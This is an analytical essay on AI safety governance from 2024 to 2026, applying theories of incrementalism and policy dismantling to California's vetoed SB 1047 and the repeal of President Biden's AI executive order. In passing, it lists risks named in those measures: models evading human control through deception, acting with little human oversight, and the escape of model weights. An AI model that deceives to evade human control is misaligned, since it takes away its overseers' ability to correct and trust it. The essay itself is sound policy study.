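# Backsliding and reversals in AI safety governance, 2024 to 2026

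## What incrementalism assumes, and what counts as a retreat

AI safety governance consists of the laws, public bodies, international agreements and company rules meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments and AI developers set up most of it in 2023 and the first half of 2024, and aimed much of it at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Between late 2024 and early 2026, many of these governments and developers weakened, renamed, delayed or dropped measures they had only just adopted. From spring 2026, the United States moved back towards pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release, while other measures stayed weak.

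Many of the early measures were modest: voluntary pledges, small testing bodies, duties to report. A common defence of modest measures is that they can grow. This is a form of incrementalism, the view that a long series of small, correctable steps can handle a problem because the gains add up. The events of 2024 to 2026 cast some doubt on that view, since the gains do not add up if the steps are undone. Whether they refute it depends on what incrementalists were assuming and how much of the early work was actually undone.

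### Lindblom's case for small steps

The American economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom gave incrementalism its classic form in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). The paper starts with an official in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the official would list every value at stake (such as full employment, reasonable business profit, the safety of small savings and avoiding a stock market crash), decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, consider every possible policy, from abolishing all prices and markets to abolishing all public controls, and choose the best. No one has the time, information or mental capacity to do this. A real official therefore picks a simple goal, such as stable prices, sets most other values aside, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, and later repeats the process.

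Lindblom thought incrementalism was a good way to make policy as well as the usual way. People can roughly foresee the consequences of small changes, because they resemble what has already happened. People who disagree about ends can often agree on a particular change. Every important interest has its watchdog, so somebody will notice what one official overlooks, and the bargaining among these watchdogs takes in more than any single planner could. Most importantly, a policymaker who moves in short steps "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly". *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) quotes this line from the 1959 article.

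Critics complained that incrementalism would suit only people who liked things as they were. Lindblom replied in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979) that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare big one. "Incremental changes add up; often more happens than meets the eye," he wrote. According to the encyclopedia article *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, Lindblom called this gradual accumulation "seriality" and expected significant change to come mainly this way, if it came at all.

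Seriality requires each step to last long enough for someone to build on it. Lindblom did little to defend this premise, and Pal argues that it conflicts with his claim that small steps are good because they are easy to reverse. If the people who took a step can easily reverse it, so can their opponents, and then nothing accumulates. Pal thinks that in practice steps tend to become harder to reverse, because decisions give rise to institutions and routines, and even a minor change acquires a coalition that will fight for it. Lindblom's own example of a reversible decision was a traffic engineer who deals with congestion by introducing a series of one-way streets. But a city that tries to restore two-way traffic can face objections from the people who now live on a quiet road.

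Pal also distinguishes remedying a policy from reversing it, which Lindblom conflated. A government that narrows a testing rule because the tests turned out to be useless is muddling through as Lindblom recommended, but one that scraps the rule because the other party wrote it has learned nothing from trial and error. Lindblom could ignore this possibility because he believed that America's two major parties "agree on fundamentals" and fight over small differences. Pal considers that an exaggeration even for the 1960s, and doubts that anyone would say it of the United States or Europe today. Lindblom's approach also requires bargainers who will accept a loss because they expect to bargain again. AI policy does not clearly meet either condition. A new government may reject the idea that frontier models need special oversight, and some advocates of oversight doubt that there will be many more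 chances to bargain.

A separate worry is that some problems are poorly suited to small steps. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, recounts the limits that the political scientist Ian Lustick identified in 1980. Trial and error works when a policy's effects vary smoothly. It works badly when there are thresholds or sudden breaks, or when a decision can't be divided, as with a large weapons purchase. Atkinson adds the collapse of a cod fishery, for which it is hard to imagine an adequate incremental response. Someone who thinks that a capable enough AI system could do irreparable damage believes that AI has a threshold of this kind. For that person, the gains must last and also add up to enough before AI reaches the threshold.

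Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, judges that Lindblom's attack on comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959, but that his positive case for incrementalism has a more mixed record. That seems right, and it supports only half of the case that incrementalists in AI policy need to make. Nobody in 2023 knew enough to write the perfect AI law, but that does not mean the imperfect measures policymakers adopted would last.

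### Cuts, shocks and reforms that stick

Lindblom's theory explains little about why a government would deliberately dismantle a policy. More recent research addresses this question. Gravey (2019), following earlier work, defines policy dismantling as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". The main text is a 2012 book by Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, *Dismantling public policy*, which treats dismantling as a choice that politicians make with credit and blame in mind. Cutting a policy pleases some people and angers others, so a politician who wants the cut also has to decide how openly to make it. The book sets out four strategies.

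- Default: nobody takes a decision to cut. The policy stays on the books while circumstances wear it down. The standard case is a welfare benefit that a government fails to raise in line with prices, and one chapter follows the indexation of benefits in four countries.
- Arena-shifting: a government moves the matter to another body or another level of government, where the cut draws less notice or someone else takes the blame. A chapter on child benefits in Spain asks whether policy there went from default to arena-shifting.
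- Symbolic action: politicians announce a cut loudly and then change little. British water policy and German waste policy supply the cases.
- Open dismantling, which the book calls active: a government decides to cut and advertises the fact, because it expects to gain by it.

Because some action is only symbolic, press releases are a poor measure of a retreat. Gravey and Jordan (2016) make a related complaint that scholars had charted the rise of talk about cutting EU rules without examining its net effect on the body of EU law. Gravey and Jordan therefore traced what had happened to policies between 1992 and 2014. Studies of AI policy need the same check, because a speech against "safety" and a cut to a testing programme can look much alike in a headline.

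The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a 1993 book around their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a name taken from evolutionary biology. In a recorded introduction, Baumgartner explains that they looked at policy over spans of 40 or 50 years and wanted to know why some policies hold steady for generations. They argue that a government can attend to only a few things at once, so it leaves most policies to specialists, who keep them stable and tend to under-react to new information. Then an election, an accident or a new way of describing the problem draws wider attention. Critics find a friendlier venue, such as a court or a different committee, and policy changes abruptly, often by more than the new information warrants.

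The lurches are larger where institutions resist change more. The preface to Jones and Baumgartner's manuscript *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* attributes most of the pattern in policy outputs to institutional friction, meaning the obstacles between public priorities and what a government ends up doing. Passing a statute requires the agreement of many people, whereas one signature is enough to issue or repeal an executive order. Atkinson describes a related theory by the political scientist George Tsebelis, in which the status quo is harder to change when more actors hold a veto and when their positions are further apart. Together, these ideas give us reason to expect that measures adopted quickly will also be reversed quickly.

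None of this rules out small steps, which Baumgartner and Jones treat as the normal form of policy change between shocks. But a shock can undo years of incremental work in a month. It can also quickly push through changes that incremental work had failed to achieve, since under their theory shocks can move policy in either direction.

The American political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some reforms survive such shocks and others don't, looking at taxation, farm subsidies, airline regulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and put a new one in its place. Passing a law is not enough, because "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted," as he told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. When Congress deregulated the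 airlines, for example, it abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition. Soon there was no agency and little of the old industry to go back to.

The history of Medicare, the US federal insurance scheme for the elderly, shows how much a reform's survival depends on who feels the benefit and when. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Lyndon Johnson's confidence that older people would mobilise to defend Medicare once they had it, and they did. In 1988 Congress passed a Medicare reform that charged the elderly premiums at once for benefits they would receive later. They protested, and Congress repealed it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, call the first pattern self-reinforcing feedback and the second self-undermining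 feedback. They complain that policy analysts ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build a constituency afterwards.

A reform can also provoke opposition. *Limiting Policy Backlash* describes how people or organisations may mobilise against a policy during or after its enactment. Even when they fail to overturn it, they can weaken its supporters and make it harder to entrench or expand. In a review of Patashnik's *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) gives the examples of the reaction against the civil rights laws of the 1960s and the ten-year campaign against the Affordable Care Act.

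AI safety measures look vulnerable by these standards. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, says the reforms in Patashnik's book served the general public without help from powerful interest groups, and often against their wishes. AI safety fits that description rather well. The main beneficiaries are the public, who gain mostly by avoiding disasters that have yet to happen, and few of them will campaign for measures such as model evaluations. The costs fall immediately on a few rich, well-organised companies. In this respect, AI safety measures are closer to the Medicare reform of 1988 than to the original scheme.

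### What each account leads one to expect

If Lindblom was right, the record from 2024 to 2026 should show many small setbacks and many repairs, with people who had a stake in a lost measure protesting until a corrected version returns. Later measures should build on earlier ones, as when a legislature makes a voluntary pledge mandatory, or a testing body gains the right to run tests it could previously run only by invitation. More measures should be in force at the end of 2026 than in mid-2024. *On democratic intelligence and failure* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to expect this growth. It finds that incrementalism in practice mostly means that policies accumulate, to the point where administrations struggle to implement them all. On that view, some delays would reflect overload rather than hostility. It would count heavily against incrementalism if governments had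 to repeat the same small step from scratch.

The dismantling literature suggests looking at how governments cut back policy. Open repeal should be common only where leaders can win credit for it, for instance by undoing a rival's work. Elsewhere, the theory predicts deadlines that slip, bills that ministers promise but never introduce, and disputes that move to a different level of government. It also predicts some noisy announcements that leave a public body's work largely unchanged. If nearly every cut turned out to be open and complete, the theory's focus on concealment would be irrelevant.

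The timing of changes is the most important evidence for or against punctuated equilibrium. If the theory is right, changes should cluster across several countries or companies soon after an event that shifts public attention, such as an election, a startling new model or a serious incident. Some should tighten governance and others loosen it. Executive action should change first and statutes later, if at all. A steady series of minor amendments unconnected with any such event would be weak evidence against the theory, because two years is a short time to test a theory about patterns that span half-centuries.

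Patashnik's work suggests which measures are likely to survive. A testing body should fare better if developers have come to rely on its work, and a law if companies have hired staff and built systems to comply with it. Pledges that changed nobody's routine should fade. Strict rules should provoke organised opposition, perhaps before they have won any supporters. A demanding law with almost no supporters would be unlikely to survive a determined campaign against it.

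These expectations are largely compatible. A shock could set off a round of open cuts that spares the bodies with strong constituencies, and small steps might resume afterwards. The main disagreement is over what makes gains last. Lindblom mostly credits ordinary bargaining among interests, while Patashnik thinks someone has to build support for them on purpose.

### Telling a retreat from a reframing

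A retreat is a change that lowers what the rules require, what anyone tests, how much money the work receives or how strictly anyone enforces the rules. A reframing changes the words for a policy or a public body and leaves its work as it was. People confuse the two constantly, partly because politicians have reasons to encourage the confusion. Five checks help to tell them apart:

1. Mandate: what does a law, an order or a company's own policy instruct people to do?
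2. Money and staff: can they afford to do it?
3. Access to models: do the testers get the model before its release, for long enough, and with enough technical freedom to find problems?
4. Legal force: what happens to a company that refuses?
5. Work actually done: how many tests did they run, how good were the tests, and did anyone act on the results?

In a hypothetical country, an AI Safety Office has 100 staff and a yearly budget of 50 million dollars. Two developers have voluntarily agreed to let it test their new models for a month before release, and last year it tested six models this way. A new minister renames it the Office for AI Innovation and gives a speech about the end of excessive caution, but its budget, staff and written mandate stay the same. So far this is a reframing, although newspapers report that the country has abandoned AI safety. Six months later the agreements expire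 and nobody renews them. The office still publishes as many papers as before, but it now gets each new model on the day of its release, like any other customer, so it no longer runs tests before release.

That is a serious retreat, although it made no headlines. The office fails the check on access and, as a result, the most important part of the check on work. Legal force has not changed because there was none to begin with, which is also why the access could end without a vote. In the terms of *Dismantling public policy*, the speech was symbolic action and the loss of access was dismantling by default.

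Adding the checks up into a score would be misleading, because a strong mandate doesn't make up for having no models to test. The checks can also change at different times. Staff may spend months finishing old projects after a minister has narrowed their mandate, so an office's work can look healthy while its prospects are poor. Delaying a law removes its legal force for as long as the delay lasts, even if the text stays the same. For a company's safety policy, the mandate is whatever the company has promised to do, and the company can usually rewrite it alone.

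"Backsliding", the usual word for these events, implies that the early measures were an improvement, which their critics deny. Some critics hold that the measures created real paperwork to address speculative dangers. Others object that rules based on the computing power used to train a model would soon be out of date, that compliance costs would shield the largest firms from competition, or that restraint would hand the lead to China. People with these views see the repeals of 2025 as corrections of error, and so as a success for Lindblom's method. The five checks cannot settle whether a government ought to test more, but they can establish that it tests less than it did, which both sides may accept. A reversal is a change of direction, so it can also be a move towards stronger measures. Those need the same care, because a new testing programme, like a repeal, may change little in practice.

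By the middle of 2024, governments and companies had a fair number of AI safety measures they could retreat from. In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI was in force and the US AI Safety Institute was operating. Britain also had an AI Safety Institute and had hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sixteen companies had made safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The European Union had adopted its AI Act, though almost none of it applied yet. Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI systems, and California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. China's binding rules on generative AI had been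 in force since August 2023.

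## The veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024

SB 1047 would have written into law commitments that the largest AI developers had already made voluntarily, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have applied to any developer that did business in California and built a large enough model. In practice that meant every big American developer, so one state could have set the rules for most of the industry.

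### What the bill would have required

The bill covered very few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model, by training it further, came under the bill only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the magazine The American Prospect, no known model had an estimated training cost as high as $100 million when the Assembly voted, so Wiener was legislating for the next generation of models. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

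SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". The bill defined these as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of similar severity. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

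Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that could arise if someone later modified the model, and when the developer would order a full shutdown. It also had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

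The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not have released the model. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about models too small for its other requirements.

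The bill would have let the attorney general sue violators for damages and court orders. Fines would have applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

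### The August amendments and the votes

Some of these provisions had been stricter until 15 August, when Wiener gave ground to critics in industry and the open-source community. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, went through the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The main concessions were these:

| Subject | Before | After |
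|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false filings |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in injury law |
| Tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
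| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar floor | No duties below $10 million of compute |
| Court orders | Text named shutdown and deletion | General power to seek an injunction |
| Pricing | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Dropped |

The change to fines probably mattered most. A company that skipped its tests but caused no harm would no longer have owed the state a fine, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to make it comply. The same amendments made a few other requirements stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the new division, and auditors would have faced binding rules.

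This was the kind of bargaining Lindblom admired, and it more or less won over one important critic, Anthropic. Anthropic (2024) had earlier offered its support if Wiener amended the bill. On 21 August it wrote to Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. Other critics did not change their position. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

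The legislature was much less divided than the industry. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

### The arguments for and against

Wiener's best argument was that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", as he put it in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, his office's statement on its final passage. The law would add little burden for companies that meant to keep their promises, and the public needed it in case they didn't. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. Hinton said that forty years ago nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come, and asked for "legislation with real teeth".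 Bengio argued for the bill in a *Fortune* op-ed. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies among the supporters.

A law can still burden a company that already does what it requires. A company can drop a voluntary test that turns out to be useless, but under SB 1047 it would not have known whether a court would later call that a failure of reasonable care, since the field has few settled practices for comparison. This seems to be the strongest version of OpenAI's complaint, reported by ThePrint, that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable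 to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Duplication was a weaker objection than uncertainty, because the bill directed developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had a more specific problem because they cannot recall a copy once it is released. Amendments in June, described in MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, made the shutdown duty less of a threat to them, and the final text applied it only to models the developer controlled. But the bill still required developers to take reasonable care that cheaply modified versions of their models, including versions with the safeguards removed, would not enable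 a critical harm. A cautious company might have decided never to release a large open model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected publicly that academic researchers depend on such models. Supporters could answer that a model should not be open if it can help with weapons after a little fine-tuning, and I don't see how an opponent could rebut that for the worst cases. The disagreement was about how likely those cases were and who should bear the risk while that was unknown.

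Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed it the next day. The American Prospect describes campaigns against it by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which hired lobbyists with ties to the governor. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies, and both had invested in OpenAI.

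### Three polls and three questions

Each side had a poll showing that the public agreed with it. In May the sponsors' pollster, David Binder Research, interviewed 800 likely voters for its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and 77 percent supported the proposal. The pollster described the proposal as requiring companies to test the most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The description did not mention any costs or objections.

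*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), conducted in August, found 28 percent in favour of the bill and 46 percent against, a result that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised. The 1,005 respondents read that a new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. They read no arguments in favour. The bill still included the new agency when Rosenblatt ran the survey, but Wiener removed it a few days later. The bill did not cover small startups unless they spent $100 million on training one model.

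A third poll, in September, is more useful. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. They listed the bill's requirements, followed by opponents' worry that it would centralise power and harm open-source AI, and supporters' worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

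The polls also disagreed about who should regulate. Rosenblatt's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent, while in the September poll 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. The condition about Congress may explain much of the difference. Most Californians probably favoured the bill once they heard a fair description of it. But support differed by 49 points between the friendliest and the least friendly wording, which suggests that few had a firm opinion. The bill had the weakness Patashnik would have looked for, which is broad approval without a constituency that would punish a governor for vetoing it.

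### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with several of the bill's premises. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

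Newsom objected first to regulating models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, criticised this reasoning in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that, on its face, Newsom was vetoing a safety bill because it didn't restrict enough models. A gap in coverage is a reason to extend a law, but the veto changed nothing for small models and spared large ones the bill's requirements.

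Still, Newsom had a point about the threshold. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that showed developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. The agency's yearly updates could not have extended the bill to cheaper models, since the $100 million floor was fixed in the statute. If a dangerous model ever cost $20 million to train from scratch, SB 1047 would not have covered it until the legislature changed the law.

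Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism fits SB 1047 badly, though it would be a good one of a law about biased hiring software, where the harm depends on the use. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same chatbot that other people use for recipes, and no list of high-risk settings would include that chatbot. The developer would also have tested the model as a whole, rather than once for each trivial use.

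Finally, Newsom wanted any law to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had raised none of these objections while there was time to change the text, and that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The last complaint is a little unfair, because a badly drawn threshold can burden harmless models and also miss dangerous ones.

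It is hard to know how much the stated reasons explain the decision. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told the public broadcaster KQED that officials without the expertise to judge the bill may have found a veto safer when so many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous.

### What survived the veto

An override takes two thirds of each house. The bill's last Senate vote met that threshold, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short, and the legislature let the veto stand. The veto lowered no existing requirement, so strictly speaking it was not a retreat. But it stopped developers' voluntary promises from becoming binding, so developers could still rewrite them.

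California kept regulating particular uses of AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), issued on the day of the veto, listed bills Newsom had signed that month on deepfakes, watermarking and the disclosure of training data. One of them, SB 896, required the state's emergency office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. Newsom also asked three experts to help design guardrails: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

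Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but its eight principles overlap a good deal with SB 1047. It favoured published safety information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It did not propose SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, or its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

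The group's view of evidence was closer to Wiener's than to Newsom's. It held that policymakers should use modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harms, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out needing them. Where evidence was lacking, the group recommended rules that would generate it, such as disclosure and incident reporting. SB 1047 contained both, so the veto blocked one way of collecting that evidence.

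The group's advice on thresholds partly supported both sides. It warned against relying on training compute alone, which predicts risk poorly, and thought compute might work best as an easily applied first filter. It also wanted regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number, which SB 1047 did not allow. But it pointed out that developers can estimate compute before training, whereas they can test a model only once it exists and observe its effects on society only after release. A rule that applies only once a system's "actual risks" are known, as Newsom preferred, therefore cannot impose duties before training begins. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) described as building on the group's recommendations.

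## The repeal of President Biden's AI order, January 2025

President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required the largest AI developers to disclose the results of their safety tests. The requirement was in force while California's legislature was debating SB 1047. President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### What the order required

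Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects ranging from visas to civil rights. Its strictest safety provision was a reporting duty for companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

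Biden's order required companies to tell the Department of Commerce which models they were training or planned to train, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order did not set a passing standard for these tests or require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

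Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 also used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

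Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The act allows the government to demand information for studies of the country's industrial base. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted that the choice was controversial, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, criticised it. Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the government needed to know how safe and secure these models were because they would go into military equipment and enemies might use them to develop weapons. This link to national defence is reasonable, but it stretches a law about industrial capacity quite far.

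Most of the other safety provisions gave work to federal agencies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, add a companion on generative AI to its existing risk framework, and start work on evaluating dangerous capabilities.
- The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.
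- The White House science office had to design a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund biology had to make grantees buy from suppliers that followed it.
- Commerce had to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to regulate agencies' own use of AI.

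### The repeal and the stated reasons

Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the repeal as fulfilling a campaign promise. Trump carried it out in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The AI order takes up one line of the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and another on sanctions in the West Bank. The preamble condemns "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

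Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", describes some existing policies as barriers to innovation, and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump criticized Biden's order more strongly that December, calling it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

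The objection to social agendas was clearly aimed at the order's commitment to advancing equity and civil rights through AI policy. The reporting duty seems unlikely to have paralysed anyone. Commerce expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A critic could answer that the main danger was that the duty might expand, because Commerce could change the thresholds without asking Congress, and its proposed rule would have let it ask about topics beyond those listed.

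Order 14179 also required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It gave OMB 60 days to revise its memos on AI, and senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### What happened to each part

Agencies had already finished much of the work when Trump repealed the order, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* pointed out. The US AI Safety Institute also had a separate legal footing, so the repeal did not close it. The main safety provisions fared as follows:

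| Part of the order | Position in January 2025 | Effect of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on generative and dual-use models | Published, voluntary | None directly |
| Study of models with open weights | Finished | None |
| National security memorandum on AI | Issued in October 2024 | Still in force, but under review |
| Agencies' own use of AI | OMB memo in force | A similar memo replaced it |
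| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | Officials had instructions to work towards making them mandatory | Instruction ended |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Commerce had instructions to propose rules | Instruction ended |
| Developers' reports on training and tests | One mandatory survey done, quarterly reports proposed | Instruction ended |

The repeal left in place the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, on which the cloud rules were based. Trump confirmed this in the White House's letter notifying Congress of the repeal.

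The rules for agencies' own use of AI survived best. OMB's new memo, M-25-21, published on 3 April 2025 as Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, kept most of the old safeguards. It did so even though the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in the White House (2025) announcement.

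The 2024 memo, M-24-10, separated AI that affected people's rights from AI that affected safety. The new memo merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must still test such a system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train the people who oversee it, offer human review and appeals, and collect feedback, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must stop or pause using systems that don't comply, and publish any waivers with a justification. One expert told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that there was "more overlap than I expected" (*OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*).

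The main losses concerned civil rights and public notice. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared the memos and found that agencies no longer have to identify and reduce discriminatory effects in advance, notify the public in plain language, or let people opt out. The new memo also exempts small, temporary pilot projects from the full requirements, but it requires a named person to sign for the risk of each high-impact system.

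The change reframed safety policy more than it weakened it. But these rules govern software that agencies use, such as a Department of Veterans Affairs model that identifies veterans at risk of suicide, and don't require developers to do anything before releasing a frontier model. The old memo didn't guarantee good practice either. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required.

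### Why one signature was enough

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can withdraw it without a vote, a public consultation or any finding that it failed. Outsiders can rarely sue to keep an order in force, because executive orders usually contain a clause stating that they create no right enforceable in court, as both of Trump's January orders do.

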